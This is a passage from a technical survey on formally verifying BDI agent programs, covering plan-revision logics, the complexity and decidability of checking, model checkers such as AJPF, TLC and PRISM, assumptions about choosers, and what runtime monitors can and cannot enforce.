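Most applications don't need an agent that can rewrite any plan at any moment. In *Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2011) allow revision only when the plan contains an action that the agent cannot execute. They present a logic that covers both normal executions and these exceptional ones, and give a complete axiomatisation for it. Alechina (2012) sets out the axioms in the lecture *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*.

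The main addition is an operator for having a plan. P(π) means that π is exactly what remains of the agent's current plan, and P(ε) that it has none. (In the original, the operator also carries the goal that the plan serves.) Earlier SimpleAPL logics left the plan base out of the formulas, so they could express what would happen if the agent executed *moveR; charge* but not that it was about to. There is also a flag x for exceptional states. The lecture's example is a robot whose action *moveR* may fail to move it, and which then uses a slow but reliable alternative, *slowR*. Here is a small program built around that rule:

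```
{room1}            moveR   {} or {-room1, room2}
{room1}            slowR   {-room1, room2}
{room2, -battery}  charge  {battery}

r:  battery <- -battery | moveR; charge
p:  charge  <- room1    | slowR; charge
```

The planning goal rule r gives the robot its plan. The revision rule p applies when the remaining plan is *charge*, the robot believes it is in room 1, and it cannot execute the plan. The description of *charge* now requires the robot to be in room 2. Under the earlier description, the robot could have charged in room 1, and p would never have applied.

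In the table of axioms, δ with a rule's name stands for applying that rule, ⟨[α]⟩ again combines the diamond and the box, and κ is the goal the plan serves. Φ is a formula that the step leaves unchanged.

| Situation | Axiom, in outline |
|---|---|
| One plan at a time | P(π) → ¬P(π′) for different π and π′; and P(ε) or P(π) for some π in a finite list |
| The next action is possible | After α, either κ is not yet achieved and P(π) is true, or κ is achieved, the plan is gone and x is true |
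| An action is not next in the plan | ¬x ∧ P(π) → [α]⊥, if π does not begin with α |
| The next action is impossible | ¬x ∧ P(α;π) ∧ "no precondition of α is true" ∧ Φ → ⟨[α]⟩(x ∧ Φ) |
| Any action in an exceptional state | x ∧ Φ → ⟨[α]⟩Φ |
| Revising | x ∧ P(πⱼ) ∧ βⱼ′ ∧ Φ → ⟨[δⱼ]⟩(¬x ∧ P(πⱼ′) ∧ Φ) |

The flag x works like the fail flag in the logic for deliberation strategies. When the wheels slip, the run goes as follows:

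| Step | Location and charge | Plan afterwards | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| apply r | room 1, flat | moveR; charge | false |
| moveR, without effect | room 1, flat | charge | false |
| charge, impossible | room 1, flat | charge | true |
| apply p | room 1, flat | slowR; charge | false |
| slowR | room 2, flat | charge | false |
| charge | room 2, charged | none | true |

At the end x is true because the robot has achieved its goal, which would also have cut short a longer plan.

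The expression for the whole program is

ξ = ((δᵣ; moveR; charge) ∪ (δₚ; slowR; charge))⁺,

and Alechina states a theorem that it picks out exactly the paths that correspond to executions. Starting in room 1 with a flat battery, the goal *battery* and no plan, the robot satisfies

[ξ](P(ε) → B battery).

Whenever the robot has no plan left, it believes its battery is charged. The condition P(ε) is needed here. [ξ]B battery is false without it, because one path through ξ ends with the robot stuck on *charge* in room 1, just before it applies p.

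Proof by structure works again because revision is now a step of its own inside the program expression. Between revisions, each action in the expression either does what the plan requires or raises the flag, so [α;β]φ and [α][β]φ are equivalent as in ordinary PDL. The finite list of plans matters too. Suppose p told the robot to try *moveR* again instead of *slowR*. It might then revise its plan a thousand times, but each time it would return to one of a few plans, and an ordinary PDL invariant proves the same box formula in finitely many steps. (The formula says nothing about a robot whose wheels slip every time. That robot never runs out of plan and never charges.)

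The lecture's axiom for successful actions needs the same correction as the SimpleAPL frame axioms: the formulas it preserves must not contain program expressions.

An agent in this logic cannot abandon a plan that is still working, even if it has found a better one. In the three-line example, the rule would never apply, because *moveR* is possible. The logic also covers only one plan at a time. Alechina considers a logic of commitment to a whole set of intentions the most interesting open challenge here. With the two plans *a; b; c* and *d; e; f*, the agent's next action is clearly *a* or *d*, but working out the next action is more complicated for more general plans. *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (2019) has a related operator, Iα, meaning "the agent intends to execute the plan α", in a logic where each plan has a precondition and a postcondition.

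### Intentions as successful futures

P(π) describes what is in the plan base, whereas Wobcke's Agent Dynamic Logic connects an agent's plan to the futures it could bring about. Its agents resemble those of PRS, an early BDI system, and their programs must be regular expressions. Executing an action means attempting it, and the attempt can fail. The possible executions form a graph with branches for success and failure, and the agent's intentions depend only on the success branches. A robot executing *moveR; charge* therefore intends to charge, even though its wheels may slip and cause the move to fail.

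The logic combines PDL with a branching-time temporal logic that has two sets of temporal operators, one for all futures and one for only the successful ones. It can therefore express both that the robot eventually charges if its attempts succeed and that it eventually charges whatever happens. The other two logics have no operator for "eventually".

The formula do(π) means that the agent is executing π, and it treats programs as the same if they offer the same choices at every step, a relation called bisimilarity. Compare

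moveR; (suck ∪ charge)  and  (moveR; suck) ∪ (moveR; charge).

Both programs allow the same sequences of actions, and no PDL box formula about their final states distinguishes them. But a robot running the first program moves before deciding what to do next, while a robot running the second decides before moving. The programs are not bisimilar, so Agent Dynamic Logic distinguishes them.

The completeness theorem covers finite theories that state which program the agent is executing. If such a theory does not prove a formula, some model makes the theory true and the formula false. The proof builds this model from states labelled with the program the agent still has to execute, and a theory that does not specify the program cannot supply these labels. This restriction is mild for verification, since the developer has the program, but it matters more for reasoning about an agent whose code is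 unknown.

| | Van Riemsdijk and colleagues | Alechina and colleagues | Agent Dynamic Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | any plan that matches a rule, at any time | a plan it cannot continue | which branch it follows after an attempt succeeds or fails |
| How long plans can grow | without limit | limited to a finite list of plans | limited to what a regular expression describes |
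| Completeness | for bounded revision, once actions and axioms agree on outcomes | for the whole logic | for finite theories that state the program |
| What it gives up | goals, tests and, for unbounded revision, finite proofs | revising a plan that still works; holding several plans | programs that are not regular expressions |

The *trip* rules fit only the first of these logics, because the robot has to remember how many steps it has left. The second logic is only a small restriction for a robot that needs a fallback for slipping wheels. Its developer can list the fallback plans in advance and get a finite proof that covers any number of attempts.

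## Which agent programs can be checked automatically, and at what cost?

A computer can settle every question that the SimpleAPL logics can express, because each program has finitely many propositions and rules. The published time bound is triple exponential, which would make even small programs impractical to check. Most of that time is due to the method, though, and a plain search through the agent's states is much faster. Checking becomes impossible in principle only for richer languages, in which agents can store unlimited data or interleave plans that call themselves.

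### Where the three exponentials come from

Alechina and colleagues verify a property by checking whether the program's axioms entail it, which amounts to testing whether a certain PDL formula is satisfiable. The usual method starts like the completeness proof in the third section. A closure of n formulas and their negations gives at most 2ⁿ candidate states. The method deletes every candidate that contains a formula ⟨ρ⟩ψ but has no ρ-path to a candidate containing ψ. A deletion can break paths elsewhere, so the method repeats the check until there is nothing left to delete. The formula is satisfiable if some surviving candidate contains it. This method takes exponential time, and Fischer and Ladner proved that every method needs exponential time on some formulas.

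Checking a PDL formula takes exponential time in the size of the program, and interleaving makes this double exponential because the number of combined positions to track grows exponentially with the number of plans. One five-step plan has about five positions, but ten such plans running together have 5¹⁰, nearly ten million. The PDL provers of the time did not support the interleaving operator, and rewriting a formula to remove it can make the formula doubly exponentially longer.

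The third exponential comes from the frame axioms. A naive generator writes one axiom for every complete description of the agent's state, and the number of descriptions grows exponentially with the number of literals. The double-exponential procedure therefore runs on an exponentially long input. The value of 2^(2^(2^n)) is 65,536 for n = 2 and about 10⁷⁷ for n = 3.

This calculation assumes that the translated program ξ(Λ) is linear in the size of the program, as Alechina and colleagues say it is. The expression they print is longer, because its union over sets of rules has seven terms for three rules and more than a million for twenty. However, there is an equivalent expression of linear size. Write Bᵢ for the block of rule rᵢ, and let

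```
N1 = B1⁺
Nk = (Nk−1 ∥ Bk*) ∪ Bk⁺
```

A run of Nₖ either uses only the k-th rule or uses at least one of the first k − 1 rules mixed with any number of repetitions of the k-th. With n rules, Nₙ therefore has exactly the same runs as ξ(Λ), and each block appears at most twice in Nₙ. For the breakfast agent, Nₙ is (B1⁺ ∥ B2*) ∪ B2⁺.

### Sixty-four axioms per action

In the theorem-proving chapter, Alechina and colleagues count the frame axioms that the naive method would produce for the vacuum cleaner. The robot is always in one of the two rooms, so its location is a single yes-or-no fact. The battery and the state of each room add three more, which makes 2⁴ = 16 belief states. Two possible goals raise the number to 2⁶ = 64, so each action would need 64 instances of axiom A3.

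Some of these 64 combinations cannot occur, because by A1 the robot never has the goal of cleaning a room that it believes is clean. Each room is either clean, dirty and a goal, or dirty and not a goal, which leaves 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The number still grows exponentially with the number of rooms.

It is far better to write one axiom for each fact that an action leaves alone. For *charge*, these are the formulas

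¬B battery ∧ l → [charge]l,

where l is any belief or goal literal that does not mention the battery. In PDL, [α]A and [α]B together imply [α](A ∧ B), so one can derive the frame axiom for any complete description from these. With ten rooms, the naive method needs 10 × 3¹⁰ = 590,490 frame axioms for *charge*, while this one needs 60. Alechina and colleagues also mention that more economical ways of writing frame conditions exist, and point to work on the situation calculus. The third exponential is therefore a cost of the naive encoding.

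### Searching instead of proving

The second exponential can also be avoided, at least for the properties φ → [ξ(Λ)]ψ and φ → ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩ψ. Every SimpleAPL action has a single outcome, and the agent's beliefs, goals and flags determine which steps are possible. To refute the box formula, a checker can start from each state that satisfies φ, follow ξ(Λ) step by step, and look for a completed run that ends with ψ false. Each situation it reaches is described by one bit for each belief, goal and flag, and a position in each plan. The number of situations is exponential in the size of the agent program, so the search takes exponential time. A slower version, which recomputes paths instead of storing them, needs only polynomial memory.

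Nobody is likely to find a method that is always fast. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether actions of this kind can reach a goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Giving each action its own rule turns any such planning problem into an agent program, and a plan exists exactly when the corresponding diamond formula is true.

How hard an agent is to check also depends on how long it runs. Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne studied the problem of deciding whether an agent succeeds at a task on every run in a given environment, for runs of limited length. If it is easy to tell whether a single run succeeds, the problem is coNP-complete. One failed run is then a short proof that the agent is unreliable, but showing that it is reliable may mean ruling out failure on exponentially many runs. If judging a single run is PSPACE-complete,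 judging the agent is no harder. SimpleAPL runs can be much longer than these results allow, since an agent with n propositions can count in binary up to 2ⁿ before it stops.

### Where checking becomes impossible

Suppose that the agent may also store two whole numbers, x and y, of any size. It can add 1, subtract 1, and test for zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two such counters can simulate any computer, using a numbered list of instructions such as "3: if x is 0, go to 5; otherwise subtract 1 from x and go to 4". This instruction becomes two planning goal rules:

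```
  <- at3 and x = 0  |  goto5
  <- at3 and x > 0  |  subtract_x; goto4
```

If we translate the whole list in this way, then under the non-interleaved strategy ⟨ξ(Λ)⟩B halted is true exactly when the simulated computer halts. An algorithm that could check this property for every agent program would solve the halting problem, so there is none. (A physical robot has finite memory, so strictly speaking the argument does not apply to it. But two 64-bit counters already have 2¹²⁸ combined values, which no search will get through.)

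A single plan that calls itself can still be checked if there are finitely many belief states. The *trip* rules in the previous section let such a plan grow without limit, but the agent works only on the front of it, so the plan behaves like a stack. The checker builds a table of pairs (s, t) such that carrying out *trip* from state s can end in state t. It gets the first entries from the rule *trip => forward; back*. It gets more from *trip => forward; trip; back* by going forward, following any entry already in the table, and going back. There are finitely many pairs, so the table eventually stops growing. The finished table shows whether every completed run of *trip* ends in a state with the desired property, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues can prove only with infinite proofs. Rules with longer heads need some extra bookkeeping.

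No algorithm can check every agent program that interleaves two recursive plans. One plan can hold the part of a Turing machine's tape to the left of the reading head and the other the part to the right, and they can pass symbols to each other through the agent's beliefs. The agent can therefore simulate any computer, even without numbers. SimpleAPL has neither numbers nor recursive plans, but in a practical language like Jason, a plan can post a subgoal that triggers the same plan again, and several such plans can be in progress at once.

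### Unlimited objects, a few at a time

Many agents deal with an unlimited number of things over time but only a few at any moment. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) proves that verification is decidable for such agents. In the situation calculus, a fluent is a relation that can change, such as "item x is at location l". An action theory is bounded by b if, in every situation the agent can reach, each fluent is true of fewer than b combinations of objects.

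Their example is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock, each of which holds at most one item. Items arrive at the dock, a robot moves them around, and they leave from the dock. Infinitely many different items can pass through, but there are never more than k + 1 in the building. (Since the definition requires *fewer* than b, the bound is k + 2, and not k + 1 as the paper has it.)

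The proof works because the actions treat all items alike. Whether a full dock always becomes empty again cannot depend on which item is in it, so a checker can merge situations that differ only in the names of the items. It can also reuse the name of an item that has left. With a dock and two storage locations, three names are enough, and there are 34 ways to place up to three named items. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the resulting finite system satisfies the same formulas as the infinite one. Their temporal logic can follow a particular item between situations only while it is still there, so reusing its name later does not change which formulas hold. Verification is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that exponential time is enough and in general unavoidable.

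This result does not apply to the counter machine because the machine has no bound. If we represent x by a pile of x items, then for every b there is a program whose pile grows beyond b. A phone that takes photos and never deletes any is also unbounded. De Giacomo and colleagues describe how to impose a bound by blocking every action that would exceed it, so that the phone cannot take a photo when its memory is full. This gives the agent a new reason to fail, and it can get stuck if nothing ever removes a photo. The alternative is to let facts lapse after a fixed number of steps. For a given b, one can first check automatically whether the original theory stays within the bound, in which case it needs no change.

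### Model checking

A model checker does without axioms. It takes a starting state and a procedure for computing the next states, generates everything the program can reach, and tests the property on the resulting graph. For the vacuum cleaner under the non-interleaved strategy, these are all the states between plans:

| State | Room | Battery | Clean rooms | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | charged | none | X1 or Y1 |
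| X1 | 1 | flat | 1 | X2 |
| Y1 | 2 | flat | 2 | Y2 |
| X2 | 2 | charged | 1 | Z1 |
| Y2 | 2 | charged | 2 | Z2 |
| Z1 | 2 | flat | both | E |
| Z2 | 1 | flat | both | E |
| E | 2 | charged | both | none |

The robot can reach only eight of the 36 combinations. Every path leads to Z1 or Z2, so both rooms are eventually clean. This proves liveness without a separate argument about termination.

In general, a checker refutes "eventually ψ" by finding a run that enters a loop and never satisfies ψ. If any infinite run avoids ψ, then a looping run does too, because an infinite run through a finite graph has to repeat a state. If we add the patrolling rule r4, S gets an arrow to a state that differs only in that the robot is in room 2, and that state has an arrow back to S. The checker prints this loop as its counterexample, so the programmer can easily see what is wrong.

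Alechina and colleagues point out that when all the frame axioms are written out, theorem proving more or less becomes model checking, because the axioms then list the transition table. At the time, they knew of no model checker for PDL. But a proof has one clear advantage, which is that the invariant proof of the commitment property would be just as short for a robot with a hundred rooms, even though each extra room at least doubles the number of possible states.

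Much of the research on model checking is about this state explosion. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2025) surveys the remedies, including compact symbolic representations of sets of states and ways of skipping equivalent orderings of independent steps. Abstractions that lose no information typically shrink the model by at most a factor of ten, which leaves it "still too large for practical verification". Jamroga's method instead removes chosen variables from the compact description of the system before the checker generates any states. Abstractions that shrink the model further are usually less precise. If the abstract model has all the behaviours of the real system and some extra ones, a safety property that holds in the model also holds in the system, but a violation may be a false alarm.

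### Checking the program that will run

Producing the model also takes work. According to *Agentproof* (2026), which presents a checker for agent workflows, an email-sorting workflow with eight nodes and seven edges takes about sixty lines of Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Agentproof extracts the same model from the workflow's code with one function call. The first substantial work on model checking a BDI language also used SPIN, translating a variant of AgentSpeak into Promela, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) lists slowness among that work's limitations. A translation must also be faithful to the original program, for the same reason that ξ(Λ) needs a correspondence theorem.

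Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids the translation by running the agent. It is part of a framework called MCAPL, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that this framework works for any BDI language with an interpreter written in Java. The agent program runs in its interpreter, which runs on Java PathFinder, a version of the Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and continue differently. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), when several agents are ready to act, the checker picks one, follows that path to its end, then backtracks and tries the next. It does not re-explore states it has already seen.

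The properties are formulas of linear-time temporal logic, with □, ◇ and operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) says the main advantage of this approach is that there is no extra level of modelling between the result and the real system. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, also stress that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and does so beforehand, so the checking does not slow the agent down. This is a real gain for deliberation strategies. Because AJPF runs the interpreter itself, it settles whether checking the weather counts as a step, which decided whether the breakfast agent got its breakfast. AJPF still does not check anything outside the agent. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*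 (2020) used it for the rover's decisions and other formal tools for the rover's links to its surroundings.

### What the checks have cost

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used AJPF to check a simulated taxi that drives on a grid, picks up passengers and avoids obstacles. When the taxi cannot avoid a collision, it should hit the obstacle that will do the least damage. The reported scenario has one ride, and the taxi starts with obstacles on three sides. The environment rates each obstacle's damage as low, moderate or high, and AJPF tries every outcome. The property held, and the check covered 25,465 states, with a longest path of 444 steps, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

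Those are a lot of states for one ride past three obstacles, and a different grid layout would need a new check. The formula is also weaker than its description in words. It requires that if the taxi at some point faces an unavoidable collision and has a low-damage option, then at some point it has the goal of hitting a low-damage obstacle. A taxi that first aimed for a worse obstacle and only later for a low-damage one would also satisfy it.

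Recent checks of other kinds of agent system show that the number of states is a poor guide to how long a check takes. *TraceFix* (2026) uses the model checker TLC on protocols that coordinate teams of agents. The smallest, for a three-agent software pipeline, has 30 states, and the largest, with seven agents, 17 message channels and 6 locks, has 7.7 million. But the median check takes less than a second and none takes more than a minute, so TLC checks well over 100,000 states a second on the largest protocol.

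*Verse* (2026) checks vehicles that move continuously, and its seven-agent scenario takes 90 seconds for 37 states. Each state covers a stretch of motion, for which the tool must calculate a region containing every path the vehicles could take. A looser region makes more behaviours seem possible, and one three-car scenario has 7 states with one calculation engine and 49 with another. In an unsafe scenario, the tool stops at the first violation. It finds this in the fourth state if the sensors are exact and in the first if they are off by up to half a metre, so the noisy case appears to need less computation only because the check ends sooner.

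AJPF is one of the slower checkers for discrete systems, since each step of the agent takes many steps of the Java interpreter. *Model Checking of vGOAL* describes one response, in which AJPF generates the graph and a faster checker such as SPIN then checks it. Other approaches build the graph from the formal semantics instead. For languages similar to SimpleAPL, researchers have written both the programs and the execution strategies in Maude, a term-rewriting language with its own temporal model checker. Researchers have also encoded the BDI language CAN in bigraphs, a graph-rewriting formalism due to Robin Milner. A proof that the encoding is faithful to CAN's semantics serves as a correspondence theorem.

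An agent that changes its plans has to be checked again. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose a robot that detects when one of its actions has stopped working, learns a new description of the action and repairs its plans. They assume the repaired agent has to be checked with AJPF again. If the new action achieves what the old one did, it may be possible to skip part of the check, but they leave open exactly when that is safe.

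### Probabilities

Some BDI tools export their graphs to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Suppose the robot from the previous section, whose wheels may slip, retries *moveR* after each failure. "The robot eventually charges" is false, because on one trace the wheels slip every time. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, that trace has probability zero, so the robot charges with probability 1 and needs about 1.1 attempts on average. For most purposes this is the more useful answer, as long as the 0.1 is right.

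*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents a BDI architecture whose programs a tool can automatically translate into PRISM models. The developer can check the model at design time, and the agent can use it at run time to predict the consequences of each option and choose the most suitable one.

### When is a model checker complete?

Although a model checker produces no derivations, it can be sound and complete for a given model, much as a logic can. If the state space is finite and the search runs to the end, the checker always either finds a violation or establishes that the property is true of that model.

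If a search stops early because it runs out of time or memory or reaches a depth limit, any violation it reports is still reliable, but finding none does not prove that none exists. Some checkers save memory by storing a short code for each state instead of the state itself. If two states have the same code, the checker skips the second and everything reachable only through it. TLC stores states this way, with codes long enough that two states are very unlikely to share one.

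The completeness theorem for SimpleAPL applies to every program in the language, whereas a completed search checks only one program, with one starting situation and one model of its surroundings. The taxi search, for example, covers only the case of three obstacles in fixed places.

### What could the agent achieve with its plans?

The tools so far check what an agent does. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, ask what a group of agents could achieve if it had certain plans. They build on alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in the group A have a joint strategy that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. In their logic, BDI-ATLES, the operator has two subscripts:

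⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ.

Here ω assigns plan libraries to some of the agents and ϱ assigns them goals. Those agents may only take actions that one of their plans recommends for one of their current goals. If no plan applies, they wait.

In the example, a simple gold-mining game, three locations A, B and C lie in a row, with the gold at C and the depot at B. The agent starts at B and its opponent at A. The agent can win by moving right, picking up the gold, moving back and dropping it at the depot. If it has plans for navigating, collecting and depositing, checking the BDI-ATLES formula confirms that it can win. If it has no plans for collecting, the opponent may win instead. Without the subscripts, the formula is true whenever winning is physically possible. A developer can check both versions, and if winning is physically possible but not with the agent's own plans, something is missing from its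 plan library or its goals.

To check "A can eventually bring about ψ", where A is a group of agents, the algorithm starts with the states where ψ is true. It adds every state from which the group can force the next state to be in the set, considering only actions that the plans allow, and repeats this until the set stops growing. This takes polynomial time in the size of the graph. But the graph also has to record which goals each agent has left, because an agent drops a goal for good once it has achieved it, and the remaining goals can't be determined from the state of the world. With three agents and four goals each, there can be up to 2¹² = 4,096 copies of each state of the world. The running time is therefore exponential in the number of agents and goals. It becomes polynomial for goals such as "keep the fuel above a threshold" that return whenever they are violated. A goal of this kind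 is active exactly when it is false, so the graph doesn't need to record it separately.

Yadav and Sardina also state that giving the agents in A more plans or goals never reduces what they can achieve. This is false under their algorithm's rule about waiting, because an extra plan can remove an agent's option to do nothing. For example, an agent at B that has the goal of being at C but no plans stands still, so it can guarantee that it stays at B. If we give it a plan for getting to C, it has to go.

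⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ is true if *some* allowed strategy brings about φ, so it assumes that the agents in A choose well among their plans. The logic can drop that assumption by leaving A empty while ω and ϱ still give our agent its plans and goals. Then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ means that φ comes about however the agent chooses among them and whatever its opponent does. The two formulas differ in the same way as "the robot can get both rooms clean" and "both rooms are eventually clean".

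This version of BDI-ATLES assumes that every agent sees the whole state of the world and that each plan is a single action. It therefore cannot yet describe a half-finished plan interfering with another, which caused most of the trouble with deliberation strategies. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses ATL to generate plans for a BDI agent rather than to evaluate its existing ones.

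## What does a proof leave open when the choices are not written in the program?

The proofs about the vacuum cleaner assume that the robot's beliefs are true, that its actions have their stated effects, that the interpreter follows a known strategy, and that nothing but the robot changes the rooms. None of these assumptions appears in the proofs' formulas, and each can fail while the others hold.

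### Four ways to lose a proved property

The robot may start in room 2 but believe that it is in room 1. If it chooses r1 first, it vacuums room 2 and concludes that room 1 is clean. It then tries to move right, bumps into the wall, charges, and vacuums room 2 again. After three plans it believes that both rooms are clean, as [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2) guarantees. The formula is still true, because it is about the belief base, but room 1 is dirty and the robot has no goal left that would make it go back. If the robot chooses r2 first, the false belief does no harm, because its attempt to move right leaves it in room 2, where it now believes it is.

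Next, suppose the beliefs are true but the filter is clogged, so that *suck* drains the battery and may leave the dirt behind. A dirt sensor keeps *clean1* out of the belief base when the dirt remains. The formula itself is false in this case, because if one attempt fails, three plans clean at most one room. The termination argument also fails. It relies on every plan lowering a total (twice the number of remaining goals, plus 1 for a flat battery), but a failed *suck* raises that total from 4 to 5. If the filter stays clogged, the robot vacuums and recharges forever. The commitment property still holds, because a robot that fails to clean room 1 keeps the goal of cleaning it.

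The proved property can fail under a different strategy, even when the beliefs and action descriptions are correct. If the interpreter interleaves plans and lets blocked ones wait, the robot can get stuck beside its charging station, as in the first section, and leave room 2 dirty.

Suppose that a dog tracks mud into room 1 after the robot has cleaned it. No action in the program makes a clean room dirty, so B clean1 → [vac⁺]B clean1 is derivable. But the formula is false if the robot's dirt sensor detects the mud. The invariant that cleaning every dirty room is still a goal also fails. The robot dropped the goal *clean1* when it cleaned the room, and no transition rule adds a goal, so the robot can stop while it believes that room 1 is dirty.

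A developer can add the dog to the model. But if the dog may come in at any step, no strategy guarantees that both rooms are ever clean at the same time, so the developer also has to assume something about the dog. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) makes such assumptions part of the specification. A contract consists of an assumption A about the surroundings and a guarantee G about the agent, and the agent fulfils it if each of its behaviours either satisfies G or violates A. If A is "the dog stays out" and G is "both rooms are eventually clean", the developer can trace a failure to either the dog or the robot. However, once the dog is in, the robot fulfils the contract whatever it does.

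Costantini argues in *Self-checking Logical Agents* that proof in advance is only partly applicable to agents in open environments, because nobody can write assumptions about events they did not think of. Designers cannot foresee the order of events, the combinations are often too numerous to compute, and an agent that learns may come to react to kinds of event that its designer never listed.

### An arbitrary chooser

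Some properties can be proved without the assumption about the interpreter's strategy. The proof instead allows an arbitrary chooser to pick any step that the transition rules permit, using the whole run so far. The chooser may be random, use a neural network or be adversarial, but it cannot edit the belief base.

Let T be the set of all traces that the rules permit, and T_c the set of traces that can occur with a particular chooser c. Since c picks only permitted steps, T_c is a subset of T. If every trace in T has the property P, then

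T_c ⊆ T ⊆ P,

so the agent has the property whatever c is like. For safety properties one can often prove that T ⊆ P, because an invariant proof checks each permitted step without using any reason for taking it. "Every dirty room is still a goal" is an example, as long as the dog stays out. If the chooser may also do nothing, waiting has to count as a permitted step. Invariants survive this addition, but deadlines do not. "Room 2 is clean within twenty steps" is a safety property, and an idle chooser violates it.

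A possibility property that holds for T may not hold for T_c. For example, the robot with the patrolling rule r4 can get both rooms clean, but not if its chooser always picks r4. If the robot can clean both rooms with a particular chooser, however, then the rules permit it.

The argument from T to T_c is also valid for liveness properties, but its premise is usually false, because T contains the trace on which the robot patrols forever. The proof then needs an assumption F about the chooser. One shows that every trace in T that satisfies F has the property, and separately that the chooser satisfies F. How strong F has to be depends on the program. If the robot has only r1 to r3 and finishes each plan before adopting another, a progress assumption is enough, namely that the chooser keeps choosing while it can. With r4 added, the chooser must also be fair to r1 and r2. If the robot is stuck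 between two blocked plans, no assumption about the chooser helps, because there is nothing left to choose.

Fairness is hard to establish when nobody understands how the choices are made. The interpreter can enforce fairness instead, for instance by applying any rule that has been applicable for the last ten choices.

What the arbitrary chooser gives up is every property that holds only because the real chooser is sensible. Suppose that the real one always cleans the room it is in before going anywhere else. Then the robot never leaves a dirty room with a charged battery. This is a safety property, but an arbitrary chooser can violate it at once by picking r2 in room 1. To prove it for all choosers, the programmer has to move the good sense into the program, here by adding a condition to r2:

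```
r2: clean2 <- battery and (room2 or clean1)
              | if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
```

From the usual starting state, the robot now has to clean room 1 first, even when someone is asleep there. A sensible chooser might have taken that into account.

The alternative is to analyse the chooser. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) does this for agents controlled by neural networks with memory, in surroundings that they only partly observe and that can change in several ways. It checks formulas of linear-time temporal logic with and without a time limit, though the problem without one is undecidable in general. *AgentGuard* (2025) instead calculates how likely a failure is. It learns a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour from its inputs and outputs as it runs, then applies model checking to that model. This probability can cover a chooser that is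 sensible most of the time, which the arbitrary-chooser argument cannot, but it depends on how well the learned model predicts behaviour that the tool has not yet seen.

### Right decisions on wrong beliefs

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues, who developed the model checker AJPF, avoid the assumption about beliefs by verifying only that the agent decides rightly given what it believes. They leave perception and motor control to other methods, such as testing, simulation and control theory.

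Luckcuck and colleagues propose a robot architecture in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images. Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, takes readings at a series of waypoints and has to keep its distance from the steel drums. One could try to use AJPF to prove that the rover never chooses a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum. But if its map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may hit the drum without violating this property.

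Fisher, Dennis and colleagues accept that their proofs cover a robot's decisions but not the outcomes. One objection is that misread sensors and slipping wheels may cause more accidents than badly chosen plans, and a proof about the plans could make people trust the whole machine. They reply that nobody can model the physical world exactly, so a proof about outcomes is only as good as the model, whereas the decision-making program is available in full. In their work on unmanned aircraft, the agent takes the pilot's place, and they check it against rules that a pilot has to follow. We expect a pilot to act properly on the instrument readings, and we test the instruments separately.

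How useful it is to prove that the agent decides correctly depends on the rest of the robot. A robot vacuum cleaner at the top of some stairs will not fall if its sensor reports the edge at least 10 cm ahead, the agent brakes whenever it believes there is an edge, and the brakes stop it within 6 cm. If the sensor misses one edge in a hundred, proving the claim about the agent makes little difference to the owner. If it misses one in ten million, faulty decisions could easily be the main danger, and the proof rules them out. Separating what the agent believes from what it decides also helps after an accident. In the architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues describe, all sensor information passes through the decision-making component, which records it. An investigator can therefore find out whether the rover misjudged where the drum was or chose to go too near it.

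### What a monitor can stop

A developer who does not trust the chooser can add a monitor that blocks some of the chooser's steps before they are executed. This removes those steps from the permitted set, so the argument about arbitrary choosers applies to the steps that are left. For example, a monitor that blocks *moveR* whenever room 1 is dirty and the battery is charged has the same effect as the new condition in r2, without changing the agent program.

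A monitor can enforce many safety properties this way, but not all. It has to observe the relevant events, detect that the next step would be a violation, and stop that step, which it cannot do when the dog takes the step. It also cannot enforce "room 2 is clean within twenty steps", because blocking actions does not clean the room, though it can report the violation at the twentieth step.

A monitor may also detect a violation late. After each event, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built rewrites the requirement into what the agent still has to do, and it reports a violation when this remainder simplifies to *false*. A remainder such as "eventually vacuum, and never vacuum" is already impossible to satisfy, but a simplifier that handles each part separately may not reduce it to *false*.

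For a pure liveness property such as "room 2 is eventually clean", there is never anything to report, because every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. (A monitor that can also read the program may be able to prove that none of the *permitted* continuations cleans the room. It then relies on an analysis of the program as well as on what it has observed.)

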